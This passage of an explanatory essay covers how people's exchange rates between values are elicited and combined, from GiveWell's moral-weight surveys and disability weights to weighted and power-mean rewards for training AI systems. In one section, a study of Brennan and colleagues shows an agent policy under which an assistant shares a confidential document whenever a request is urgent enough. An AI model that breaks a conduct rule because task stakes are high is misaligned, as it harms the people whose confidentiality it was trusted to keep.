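Prediction markets deal with this problem by letting people bet on future events. People who know more have a reason to bet more, and those who know little have a reason to stay out. Bets can't settle exchange rates between values, though, because no event will ever show how many bags of trash are as bad as a gallon of gasoline, so there is no way to decide who wins.

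Conitzer and colleagues suggest rewarding people whose answers are close to those of later participants. This could encourage careful answers when people share evidence and expect others to reach similar conclusions, but it also rewards conformity. Suppose a forester thinks an acre is as bad as 600 bags, but expects most later participants to say 300. The forester earns more by answering 300, even if the others are mistaken. If early answers are public, they may also influence the later ones that determine the reward. And a small payment for accuracy won't persuade someone to answer honestly if they stand to lose far more from a high tax.

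Their other proposal separates experts from voters. Experts explain the facts, such as how much methane a landfill emits, and voters then decide how much those facts matter. This lets people who started out uninformed vote without guessing. But the choice of experts, and of which facts they present, can influence the result as much as the choice of questions. If the briefing is one-sided, all the voters may make the same error, and a truthful rule won't correct it.

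## Where do the numbers come from, and how have they been combined in practice?

The rules for combining rates take people's answers as given, but those answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2019, the research organisation IDinsight asked 1,820 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya to weigh saving lives against raising incomes. GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities, paid for the survey and reported the results in *Research on Moral Weights* (2019). By one method, respondents valued saving a young child's life as much as doubling the consumption of 143 people for a year, while another method gave 318 people for the same respondents.

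### Asking for a rate

The simplest method is to ask people for the rate directly, as in the examples so far, but few people have such a number in mind. Conitzer and colleagues expected voters to be uncomfortable naming a single figure and suggested letting them give a range instead.

The logarithmic distance rule also works for ranges. A person's penalty is zero if the group's rate lies inside their range, and otherwise it is the logarithmic distance from that rate to the nearer end. For a single pair, the best rate is then the median of all the endpoints. If three people answer 1 to 3 bags, 2 to 4 bags and 8 to 50 bags, the endpoints in order are 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 50, so any rate from 3 to 4 is equally good. Someone who knows little about landfill can answer 0.01 to 1,000, which adds one endpoint at each extreme and leaves the median unchanged. Ranges therefore let people with little knowledge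 avoid influencing the result, without anyone having to judge their expertise.

Ranges also allow for small inconsistencies. If a person values an acre of forest at 100 to 300 gallons and a gallon at 1 to 3 bags, an acre could be worth anywhere from 100 to 900 bags. Their answers contradict each other only if the range they give for an acre in bags lies entirely outside that.

Health researchers have often used person trade-off questions, which compare benefits to different numbers of people. Suppose someone thinks an extra year of life for 1,000 healthy people is as good as an extra year for 2,500 blind people. A year with blindness then counts for 0.4 of a healthy year, so blindness has a disability weight of 0.6, on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death. In a second version, respondents say how many blind people would have to regain their sight for a year to match the extra year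 for 1,000 healthy people. The answer consistent with the first is 1,667, because each blind person would gain 0.6 of a healthy year.

Many people cannot answer both versions consistently without giving up a moral belief. Someone who thinks blind people's lives are as worth saving as anyone else's will answer 1,000 to the first version, which gives blindness a weight of 0. The same person may still think restoring sight is very valuable and answer 1,667 to the second.

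### Inferring a rate from choices

In a choice experiment, respondents choose between packages instead of stating a number, and a statistical model works out which rate best explains their choices. In the Ghana and Kenya survey, people imagined deciding for their community. One question offered a choice between a program that saves six young children and gives $1,000 each to five families, and one that saves five children and gives $1,000 each to ten families. The first program saves one more child and the second makes five more cash transfers, so the choice shows which of these the respondent values more.

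The usual model, called a logit, works with the odds of each choice. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds of choosing the life-saving program is

b × (extra lives saved) − c × (extra transfers given up),

and the exchange rate from a life to transfers is b/c. Here is an invented example in which one program always saves one more child:

| Extra transfers in the other program | Share choosing to save the extra child | Natural logarithm of the odds |
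|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70% | 0.847 |
| 80 | 55% | 0.201 |

Forty more transfers lower the last column by 0.647, so c is about 0.0162. With no extra transfers, the last column would be 0.847 + 0.647 = 1.494, which is b. Dividing b by c gives about 92 transfers for a child's life. The model predicts an even split at this offer, so in this simple case the result resembles a median.

Redfern, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*, estimate that a child's life is worth 91.1 transfers, based on 1,601 people who passed two comprehension checks. The standard error is 44.2, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 178.

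Rates from such a model are always consistent because its coefficients form a weight vector. The model assumes that everyone has the same underlying values and that differences between people's choices are noise. It can also produce numbers that make no sense as weights. In a second experiment, the same respondents chose between programs that save people of different ages. With a child under five counted as 1, the model gave a weight of 0.79 to people aged 5 to 18, 0.11 to people aged 19 to 40, and −0.71 to people over 40. Taken literally, the negative weight means that saving more people over 40 makes a program worse. Redfern and colleagues reject that reading, since nobody they interviewed argued against saving older people. Many respondents had chosen the younger group regardless of how many people each program would save, and a model with a constant exchange rate cannot describe those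 choices.

### Do people have stable rates?

When people in this survey faced the same choice twice, 92% answered the same way in the experiment on lives and cash, and 85% did in the one on ages. But consistent answers don't show that someone has an exchange rate, because a person who always picks the program that saves more lives would also answer the same way both times.

Tests that change the amount at stake are more demanding. IDinsight described a disease that kills 20 in 1,000 people over ten years, and asked what people would pay for a product that cuts that risk by 5 or by 10 in 1,000. Among respondents who understood the probabilities well enough, the average after adjusting for local prices was $393 for the smaller cut and $754 for the larger, which is nearly proportional to the reduction in risk. However, each person answered both questions and could have just doubled their first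 answer. Among first answers alone, people offered the larger cut would pay 1.5 times as much as people offered the smaller one, so the implied value of a life is about $90,000 if the survey opens with the small cut and $67,000 if it opens with the large one.

The problem is much worse when the amounts are further apart. GiveWell reports that people in a pilot study of 94 would pay only twice as much for a vaccine that was 30 times as effective. The value of a life calculated from the larger reduction in risk is then a fifteenth of the value calculated from the smaller one. Part of the problem is arithmetic, since only 34% of the main sample knew at the first attempt that a risk of 1 in 100 is greater than 2 in 1,000. But the car-safety study described earlier found the same insensitivity, so it is not limited to respondents with little schooling.

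The numbers also depend on how the question is asked. When Redfern and colleagues asked what people would pay, saving a child under five was worth 1.1 times as much as saving an adult under 40. When they asked the same people to choose between programs for the community, the ratio was 9.1. They think the strong preference for children is real and the payment questions fail to measure it. Both numbers may also be right, because people could value lives differently when spending on their own child than when deciding what their village should do.

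*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) offers more encouraging evidence that people can make coherent trade-offs. Respondents considered a war that one country is certain to win. That country can fight on conventionally, which kills drafted soldiers, or bomb civilians so that the enemy surrenders sooner. In one version, about six soldiers are saved for every four civilians killed, and respondents can choose any mixture. The experimenters varied how many civilians had to die to save a given number of soldiers, and checked whether each person's judgments could all come from one stable ranking of outcomes. They report that the judgments were coherent in this sense, even among people who chose a compromise between the two extremes. A later exchange with the psychologist Joshua Greene, which includes *Reply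 to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023), is about which mental processes produce these judgments.

This is good evidence that people can trade moral values against each other sensibly, but it does not support fixed weights. Someone with a constant rate would almost never compromise. If one civilian's death is always as bad as two soldiers' deaths, killing four civilians to save six soldiers is always wrong, so the right amount of bombing is none. If killing four civilians saved ten soldiers, the right amount would be as much as possible. People who choose a compromise must therefore have marginal rates that change as the deaths increase. The dilemma also involves comparing lives with lives, which people seem to find easier than comparing lives with money.

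### Refusing to trade

In 1997, Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca coined the term "protected values" for values that people refuse to trade for anything else, especially money. They found that people who hold such values also tend to ignore quantity, so destroying a small amount of something protected seems as wrong to them as destroying a lot. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has shown that even considering such a trade can offend people. In one of his experiments, people read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on saving a boy's life or on other hospital needs. They thought worse of an administrator who deliberated for a long time, even one who finally saved the boy, but better of one who took longer to choose which of two boys to save.

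In the experiment on lives and cash, many respondents in Ghana and Kenya refused to trade one for the other. Overall, 38% always chose to save the extra child, even against $10 million in cash transfers, and another 8% always chose the cash. Always choosing the child was far more common in Ghana (52%) than in Kenya (24%).

IDinsight tried again in 2025 with pilots in Kenya and India. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes the extra comprehension checks, time to think, and payment schemes meant to reward honest answers. These changes did not make preferences more consistent, and about a quarter of the Kenyan sample still refused any amount of cash. When the choice was between cash for others and access to family planning for a young woman, nearly everyone refused to choose the cash.

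A rule for combining rates has to account for these people somehow. The median can count a refusal as an infinitely high rate and still be finite, as long as fewer than half the group refuses. In GiveWell's figures, about half of the people who switched to cash did so at $30,000 or less per life, so dropping everyone who refused in either direction gives a median of about $30,000. Keeping them in, with the 8% as the lowest answers and the 38% as the highest, raises the median above $30,000. In Ghana alone, most people refused, so there is no finite median.

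The geometric mean requires a substitute number for a refusal, as it does for an answer of 0. Recording refusals as $100 million instead of $10 million, the highest amount on offer, would multiply the group's rate by 2.4. The logarithmic distance rule can avoid this choice by treating a refusal as "at least $10 million". The refusal then has the same upward effect on the group's rate as any other answer above that rate.

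In the invented logit example, suppose 38% of people always save the extra child. Removing them lowers the share choosing the child from 70% to 52% at 40 transfers, and from 55% to 27% at 80. The same calculation then puts a child's life at about 42 transfers instead of 92. Choosing to leave refusers out therefore means choosing a lower value for a life, because it removes the people who care most about saving lives.

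Before choosing among these treatments, it helps to find out why respondents refused. Some would not switch because they doubted that the cash would be handed out or spent well, which is a belief about the program. Others said that life is sacred, but even they may reconsider. In 2000 Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people often gave up a claim that a value was absolute once they had thought about counterexamples. If someone still refuses after such questions, the group could take lives out of the set of rates and protect them with a fixed rule. But a funder with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on saving lives, and that decision implies a rate even if nobody states it.

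### Health, biodiversity and resources

Life-cycle assessment adds up the damage a product does from raw materials to disposal. To compare two products, an analyst needs exchange rates between kinds of damage, such as illness and species loss. Japan's LIME method gets these rates from surveys of the public. It covers human health, biodiversity, primary production (the growth of plants) and social assets, such as crops and fisheries.

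LIME's first survey, based on interviews with 400 people, gave human health the most weight and biodiversity the second most. The second version reversed that order. The third covered the G20 countries instead of only Japan, with a choice experiment in each. The packages that respondents chose between included a cost, so the model can express every kind of damage in money. Both the model and the common unit ensure that the rates are consistent.

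The average conceals how much people disagree. The G20 respondents fall into four groups with quite different weights, each set scaled to add up to 1:

| Group | Share of respondents | Human health | Social assets | Biodiversity | Primary production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
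| Average by size of group | | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The average weights for human health and biodiversity are about equal. But the two largest groups, which together make up 71% of respondents, disagree sharply. The largest gives biodiversity three times the weight of health, and the second largest gives health five times the weight of biodiversity. The geometric mean could not have combined the four groups' weights, because group 4 gives social assets a weight of zero.

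People also tend to give biodiversity more weight where incomes and life expectancy are higher. In the ten high-income countries, 60% of respondents belong to a group with weights of 0.39 for biodiversity and 0.14 for health. A single set of rates for the G20 therefore depends on how many people the survey reaches in each country, or on how it weights the countries afterwards. The same issue arises in *Weighting factors for LCA*, which uses a more recent choice experiment for the United Nations Environment Programme to set worldwide weights for human health, ecosystem quality, and natural resources and ecosystem services.

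The European Union took another route for its Environmental Footprint, a standard method for measuring the impact of products. Sala, Cerutti and Pant (2018), in *Development of a weighting approach for the Environmental Footprint*, combined a survey of the public, a survey of specialists in life-cycle assessment, and the scores of an expert panel. They averaged the resulting weights for 16 kinds of impact. Then they multiplied each by a robustness factor, which is lower when the impact is harder to measure, and rescaled the results to add up to 100%. Four of the 16 show the effect:

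| Impact | Average weight | Robustness factor | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 12.9% | 0.87 | 21.1% |
| Water use | 9.7% | 0.47 | 8.5% |
| Fine particles in the air | 5.5% | 0.87 | 9.0% |
| Toxic substances that cause cancer | 6.8% | 0.17 | 2.1% |

The final rates are consistent because they come from a single list of weights. The method first puts all the impacts on a common scale by dividing each one by the world average per person. But the rates no longer match the judgments of the people consulted. These people gave climate change about twice the weight of cancer-causing substances, but in the published list it has ten times their weight. Fine particles also rank above those substances in the published list, although they ranked lower in the averaged judgments.

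The practical reason for this is that, if estimates of toxicity are very unreliable, giving them full weight could let errors decide which product looks better. However, a harm does not become smaller because it is hard to measure, and a company that replaces a well-measured pollutant with a poorly measured one will look as if it has improved. Sevenster (2018), in *PEF weighed and found wanting*, calls the result a "poor, semi-qualitative approximation" that mixes panel judgments with uncertainty, the properties of the pollutants and the distance from policy targets. Publishing the value weights unchanged and reporting the uncertainty beside each product's score would be clearer.

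### Disability weights

The Global Burden of Disease studies estimate how much healthy life people lose to each disease and injury. Adding early deaths to years of illness requires a disability weight for every condition. For the first study, in the 1990s, panels of health professionals answered both versions of the person trade-off question described above and had to reconcile their answers.

Since the 2010 study, the weights have come from surveys of the general public. About 60,900 people took part in two rounds. The first used interviews in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, plus an online survey, and the second covered four European countries. Participants read short descriptions of two people with different health problems and said which person was healthier. The combined results cover 235 health states, and later editions of the study still use them.

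The model places every health state on one line, with distances estimated from how often people disagree. If 69% say that the person with condition A is healthier than the person with condition B, the two conditions are half a unit apart. If 84% say so, they are one unit apart. These distances show how the conditions compare with each other, but not with death. The online survey therefore included questions that compare preventing deaths with preventing cases of lasting illness, and the answers determine where each condition falls between 0 and 1.

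As with the choice experiments, the model keeps the values consistent by giving each health state only one number. Here, though, the model also uses disagreement to measure how far apart two states are. If half the respondents think deafness is far worse than chronic back pain and the other half think the reverse, the model treats the two as equally severe, just as it would if everyone thought they were almost equally bad and guessed.

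Rankings from most of the countries agreed closely with the pooled results, which suggests that people broadly agree on which conditions are less healthy. But we can infer little from that order about how many years of illness are as bad as a year lost to death. Only the online respondents, who were unusually well educated, answered the questions needed to determine that number.

The weight for blindness shows how much can depend on the approach. GiveWell (2020) notes that it was 0.6 in 2008. It fell to 0.195 in the 2010 study and 0.187 in the 2013 study. Under the 2008 weight, a year lost to death was as bad as 1.7 years of blindness, and under the 2013 weight it was as bad as 5.3. Opinion about blindness probably didn't change that much. But the respondents changed from professionals to the public, and the main question changed from which lives or cures to prefer to which of two people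 is healthier. The newer question may miss some of the harm of blindness, because a blind person can be healthy in every other way and still have lost a great deal.

### Lives and income

GiveWell uses disability weights as one part of a larger set of exchange rates. It compares charities that prevent deaths, treat disabilities and give money to poor households by measuring them all against one unit, the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year.

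At first, GiveWell's own staff supplied the rates. GiveWell calculated each charity's cost-effectiveness separately with each staff member's weights and used the median result. Like the geometric mean of scores for whole options described earlier, this method ranked one option above another whenever everyone did, but the recommendations were not based on a single set of weights. GiveWell dropped the method for other reasons. The results could change a lot when people joined or left, and staff knew little about the lives of the people affected.

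The Ghana and Kenya survey was meant to help with the second problem. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* gives central estimates of $65,906 for averting the death of a child under five and $40,721 for anyone older. Each matches the arithmetic mean of the results from the payment questions and the choice experiment. Those results can be turned into GiveWell's unit by dividing by $286, the estimated cost of doubling one person's consumption for a year:

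| | Death under age 5 | Death at 5 or older |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | about 48 | 85 |
| Survey, payment questions | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choice experiment | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell's choice, November 2019 | 100 | 100 |

GiveWell used judgment rather than a formula to set both values at 100. It moved towards the survey's results, gave both age groups the same value because it was so uncertain, and chose round numbers to signal a lack of precision. It did not trust the survey enough to move further, because the refusals had pushed up the estimates and some of the detail looked like chance. For example, the estimates for children aged seven and eight were far higher than those for children aged six and nine.

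GiveWell surveyed about 70 of its largest donors in 2020 to get weights for each age. It then averaged three sets of weights, giving 60% to the donors, 10% to one staff member whose views were close to the staff median, and 30% to years of life lost, which is the number of years a person could still expect to live. GiveWell also used this last set in place of the results from the survey in Ghana and Kenya, because the two looked broadly similar. It then scaled the result so that the average malaria death was still worth about 100.

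The current weights, which GiveWell (2025) sets out, still rest on that mixture:

| Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Averting a year of healthy life lost to disability | 2.3 |
| Averting the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Averting the death of a five-year-old | 134 |
| Averting the death of a forty-year-old | 86 |

Averaging the weights and using a common unit make these rates consistent, but the average depends on how each source is scaled beforehand, as explained earlier. Combining the sources also hides a disagreement about who should decide. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* suggests that the approach may make GiveWell one of the world's most democratic private foundations. The survey helped double the value of a young child's life relative to income. In the weights by age, however, the 1,820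 respondents are represented only by a substitute that nobody in Ghana or Kenya chose, and 70 donors have most of the influence.

A common unit makes it possible to calculate exchange rates between things that nobody was asked to compare, such as disability and income. GiveWell divides the value of averting a death by the years of life remaining and averages this over people aged ten and above, which gives 2.3 doublings of consumption per year of life. It then multiplies by a condition's disability weight. Clubfoot, a deformity that makes walking painful, has a weight of 0.237, so correcting it for 50 years is worth 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 27 doublings of consumption. Averting the death of a one-year-old is worth 127 doublings, or about 4.7 such corrections. No one in any of the surveys compared clubfoot with income. If a new study changed clubfoot's disability weight as much as the weight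 for blindness changed, this rate would move by a factor of three, though GiveWell checks such weights against other evidence before using them.

In 2025 GiveWell stopped relying on a single rate between lives and income. Under its standard weights, saving a life is about 100 times as valuable as doubling someone's income for a year, so few programs that raise incomes meet its threshold for funding. Some of its donors, staff and the people its programs serve value income more highly. GiveWell (2025) therefore set aside up to $10 million for the first year of an expanded effort on programs that raise incomes, and judges them at a rate of about 50 instead of 100.

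The two rates contradict each other. Preventing malaria in childhood also tends to raise people's incomes later, and GiveWell counts that benefit at the standard rate. It therefore values the same increase in income twice as much when it comes from a cash transfer as when it comes from malaria medicine. The contradiction is deliberate and affects only $10 million, less than 3% of what GiveWell directed to programs in 2024. Elie Hassenfeld, its chief executive, says in GiveWell's *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty* that these are philosophical questions without clear true answers, and that GiveWell has no particular advantage in settling them. A single rate of, say, 70 would have been consistent but matched neither view. Dividing the budget allocates some of the money according to each view and keeps the disagreement visible to donors.

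## How are people's exchange rates built into an AI system's reward?

Training an AI system by reinforcement learning requires a single number for each thing the system does, whereas a charity can keep two exchange rates and decide which one applies to each grant. After the system acts, a reward function turns the result into a number, and training adjusts the system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward.

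Developers usually want several things at once, such as replies that are both helpful and harmless. They can score each objective separately and then combine the scores, a step called scalarisation. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, observe that nearly all earlier work on training language models with several objectives uses a weighted sum:

reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_m r_m,

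where r₁ to r_m are the scores and w₁ to w_m are the weights. The weights form a weight vector, so their ratios are consistent exchange rates. If harmlessness has weight 0.6 and helpfulness has weight 0.4, one point of harmlessness is worth 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 points of helpfulness.

### Rescaling a score changes the rates

A point of harmlessness is whatever the scoring model produces, unlike an acre or a gallon, which anyone can check. Changing that model can therefore change the exchange rate between harmlessness and another value, even if the published weights stay the same.

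Suppose a user asks a risky question, and the system can give a full answer or a cautious one:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Reward | Reward if harmlessness scores double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 3 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Cautious answer | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

With weights of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness, the full answer gets the higher reward. If the developers replace the harmlessness model with one that ranks replies identically but gives scores twice as large, the cautious answer gets the higher reward, because each point on the old harmlessness scale is now worth 3 points of helpfulness instead of 1.5. To keep the original rate, the developers would have to halve the weight on harmlessness.

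The amount that a value counts in the reward can easily change by accident. Scoring models often learn from people's comparisons of two replies, under the assumption that the difference between the replies' scores determines how often people prefer the higher-scoring one. A difference of 1 point means that people prefer it 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 points means 88%. If a new team of raters follows the guidelines on harm more closely and so agrees more often, the harmlessness scores spread out and harmlessness counts for more in the reward.

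A common remedy is to divide each score by its standard deviation. This removes the effect of the scoring model's units, but it makes the exchange rates depend on the sample of requests used. Suppose helpfulness has a standard deviation of 1, while harmlessness has 0.5 on everyday requests and 2 on a sample with many dangerous requests. If harmlessness has 1.5 times the weight of helpfulness, an original point of harmlessness is worth 3 points of helpfulness when developers use the everyday sample and 0.75 when they use the other. Equal-variance scaling of people's weights had the same weakness, since it depended on the list of projects.

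Defining the rate by examples is safer. The developers could pick pairs of replies that people consider equally good overall, then choose weights that give both replies in each pair the same reward. If the scoring model changes, they can recalculate the weights from the same pairs.

### Objectives that should stay in balance

A weighted sum lets a very high score on one objective make up for a very low score on another. Suppose three replies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on helpfulness and harmlessness. No weights make the balanced reply the best. If the weights add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so one of the lopsided replies gets a reward of at least 5, while the balanced one gets 4. Choosing between the lopsided replies at random would give an average of 5 on each objective, but each reply would still score 0 on one of them.

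Xiong and Singh therefore study a power mean, the same family of averages that appeared in Aczél and Saaty's theorem:

reward = (α₁r₁^p + α₂r₂^p + … + α_m r_m^p)^(1/p), with p no greater than 1,

where the α's are weights that add up to 1. With p = 1 this is the weighted sum. A lower p gives more importance to the objective that is doing badly, and as p falls towards minus infinity the reward becomes the lowest of the scores. With p = 1/2 and equal weights, the lopsided replies get 2.5 and the balanced one gets 4.

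Under a power mean, the exchange rate is marginal and depends on the current scores. With p = 1/2 and equal weights, one point of harmlessness is worth √(helpfulness/harmlessness) points of helpfulness for small changes. That is 3 points if helpfulness is 9 and harmlessness is 1, and 1 point if both are 4. Like the prices in an automated market maker, these rates are consistent at any set of scores.

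Power means also depend on where each score's zero lies. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change which reply wins under a weighted sum, but with p = 1/2 it raises the lopsided replies to 14.6 and the balanced one only to 14, so the balanced reply no longer wins. Comparisons between replies reveal only differences in scores, so they can't be used to find the zero point. Xiong and Singh set it by assuming that a known baseline model has the same average score on every objective. That assumption affects the exchange rates as much as the weights do. At p = 0, where the power mean becomes the weighted geometric mean, doubling one objective's scores no longer affects the choice, but moving its zero point still does. At the extreme where only the lowest score counts, the weights have no effect, and only the scales determine which objective is doing worst.

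### Changing the weights after training

Training builds the exchange rates into the system's behaviour, so changing the weights may mean training it again. Weighted sums allow a way to avoid this retraining, which Xiong and Singh credit to Shi and colleagues. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Under the standard form of that penalty, the best model for a weighted sum gives each reply a probability proportional to the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities from models trained on one objective each.

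For example, suppose only two replies are possible. A model trained for helpfulness gives the full answer 80% of the time, and a model trained for harmlessness gives it 20% of the time. If helpfulness has weight 1/4 and harmlessness 3/4, the combined odds of a full answer are 4^(1/4) × (1/4)^(3/4) = 1/2, so the combined system gives one a third of the time. The developers can try other weights without further training.

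The formula does not work for other power means. Xiong and Singh's method sets a target, such as a power mean of at least 0.5, and repeatedly finds the weighted sum that moves the system's average scores most directly towards it. Each step needs only a weighted sum, so it can use the shortcut. They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2, with p = 1/2 and seven steps. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, the final distance from the target was 0.015, compared with 0.078 for the better of two methods based on a fixed weighted sum. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the corresponding distances were 0.229 and 0.808.

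The comparison favours their method because it is the only one of the three that aims at this target. When humour replaced helpfulness, the method's advantage over the better alternative was often small, and in one of the five settings the alternative was slightly closer to the target. The method lets developers try different values of p and different weights without retraining the model each time.

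### Tradeoffs that depend on the situation

People may accept a tradeoff in one situation and refuse it in another. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study an agent that can either complete its task or follow a rule of conduct when the two conflict. Their fixed linear policy completes the task with probability

1/(1 + e^−(θ_T u_T − θ_C u_C)),

where u_T and u_C measure how much is at stake for the task and for conduct, and θ_T and θ_C are fixed weights. They prove that if θ_T is positive, raising the stakes of the task brings this probability as close to 1 as one likes, even in situations where people never approve of completing the task. An assistant with such a policy will almost certainly share a confidential document if the request is urgent enough. Setting θ_T to zero prevents this, but the agent then completes the task at most half the time, even where people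 usually want it done.

Their numerical example has 144 situations, one for each combination of 12 levels of task stakes and 12 levels of conduct stakes. When the conduct stakes are below 2, people reward the task more often the more the task stakes exceed the conduct stakes. When the conduct stakes are 2 or higher, as in 60 of the situations, people never reward the task. The best fixed weights are 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for conduct, so one unit of conduct is worth about 1.37 units of task. With these weights, when the conduct stakes are 2.5, the agent breaks the rule more often than not once the task stakes exceed 3.4.

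The alternative is a learned policy that keeps a separate count for each situation. With a neutral starting point, it completes the task with probability (1 + k)/(2 + n), where n is the number of times the situation has come up and k is the number of times people rewarded completing the task. The formula does not include the stakes, so a more valuable task does not make a violation more likely.

Brennan and colleagues judge policies by how quickly a population of copies would grow if only the copies that took the rewarded action reproduced. Growth is fastest when the share of copies taking each action matches how often people reward it. By this measure, the best fixed weights lose 0.074 per generation, so the population falls about 7% further behind the ideal each generation. After 20,000 generations, or about 139 encounters with each situation, the learned policy loses only 0.005.

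In this example, though, fixed weights fit badly only because people never reward the task in some situations. In all the others, their judgments follow the linear formula exactly, with both weights equal to 2. The best fixed weights are a compromise, so they lose growth on both sides of the threshold. Weights of 2, combined with a ban on completing the task at conduct levels of 2 or more, would lose no growth. The example therefore supports adding firm limits to a weighted sum more than it supports giving up weights.

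The learned policy has weaknesses too. It needs about nine encounters with each situation before it does better than the fixed weights, and in a new situation it completes the task half the time. Later training that rewards only the task can also undo this learning. After 100 encounters in which people rewarded good conduct, it takes another 100 that reward the task before the policy favours the task, but the first violation is more likely than not to occur within the first 12 of these. Brennan and colleagues find that a built-in prohibition avoids this problem but cannot adapt if the rule is mistaken.

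### Objectives with different discount rates

Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. If different objectives have different discount factors, no fixed exchange rate between them stays correct for long.

Suppose a planning system values a point of forest protection and a point of fuel savings equally today, but for each year of delay it multiplies the value of forest protection by 0.8 and the value of fuel savings by 0.4. When it plans today for year 3, a point of forest protection counts for 0.8³ = 0.512 and a point of fuel savings for 0.4³ = 0.064, so forest protection is worth eight times as much. The system therefore plans to give up 5 points of fuel savings in year 3 for 1 point of forest protection. But if it applies its original weights when year 3 arrives,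 the two are worth the same again, and it abandons the plan.

Silviu Pitis proved a general version of this in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023). A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action. He showed that, under a set of plausible axioms, no Markovian reward can combine Markovian objectives whose discount factors may differ. The combined reward must also depend on the past. His remedy adds one number per objective to record how that objective's weight has changed since the start.

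In the example, the system would multiply the weight on forest by 0.8 each year and the weight on fuel by 0.4. It would then carry out its plans, and its rates at any one date would be consistent because they come from a single weight vector. But the value of forest in terms of fuel doubles every year, to about 1,000 after ten years. The objective with the highest discount factor eventually outweighs all the others, and people who agree on today's rate may not have meant to agree to that outcome.

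### One set of values for everyone

All these methods take the weights as given, so if many people supply them, a developer has to combine their answers first. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) describes each person by a table of preferences between values and a table of how far various actions promote or harm each value. Both tables matter because people may share a value but apply it differently. For example, people show respect at funerals by wearing black in some cultures and white in others.

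Their method looks for the group table R that minimises

Σ w_i |R_i[j,k] − R[j,k]|^p,

where the sum covers every person i and every pair of values j and k, R_i[j,k] is how strongly person i prefers j to k on a scale from 0 to 1, and w_i is that person's influence. With p = 1, each entry of the group's table is the median of people's answers, and with p = 2 it is their mean. As p grows, the largest disagreement counts for more and more, and in the limit the method minimises that disagreement alone. If three people answer 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the result is 0.3 with p = 1, 0.47 with p = 2 and 0.55 in the limit, halfway between the two extremes.

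They tested the method on data from the European Values Study for 34 countries. For each country, they treated the share of people who call religion important as the strength of its preference for religiosity over permissiveness. The combined European preference is:

| p | Countries count equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
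| Infinity | 0.580 | 0.580 |

The figures for p = 2 and p = 3 come from the follow-up paper, *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024). When countries are weighted by population, the combined result for Europe favors permissiveness if p is 1 or 2 and religiosity if p is 3 or more, so whoever chooses p can determine the result.

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = infinity egalitarian. At p = infinity, the result is the midpoint between Georgia, at 0.94, and Czechia, at 0.22. The other 32 countries have no effect on it, and neither does population. "Egalitarian" is a generous label for this method, because it protects whoever holds the most unusual opinion, and that person may not be badly off.

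The 2024 paper also uses a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Residents divided 100 points among six policies and explained their choices, and researchers used both to estimate how each of 795 people ranked five values. The average positions in the combined ranking, where 1 is the top, are:

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
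|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| Infinity | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

In the limit, all five values tie, so the ranking gives no guidance. The largest gap between where a person ranks a value and where the group ranks it falls from 3 places to 2, while the average gap rises by 8%.

The second table, which records which values are relevant to which policies, is uninformative at both extremes of p. With p = 1, no value counts as relevant to any policy, because no link has majority support. Even the most popular link, between leadership and the policy in which the municipality takes the lead, has only 45% support. As p approaches infinity, every link gets 0.5. For this table, p = 2 is the most useful setting because it gives the share of people who see each link.

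Neither dataset produces exchange rates among three or more values. The European example has only two values, so its rates cannot contradict each other, and positions in a ranking do not show how much one value is worth in terms of another. If a group used the method for three values, it would settle each pair separately and could produce inconsistent rates. Suppose the strength of a preference is one value's share of the pair's combined weight, so that a rate of 3 becomes 0.75. For the earlier votes on gasoline, trash and deforestation, the method with p = 1 returns the inconsistent medians of 2, 4 and 2. With p = 2, it returns 1.25, 1.5 and 1.70, which are also inconsistent because the third rate should be the product of the first two, 1.88.

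Fitting one score per value, as the logarithmic distance rule and logarithmic least squares do, would avoid this problem.

### Several agreements instead of one

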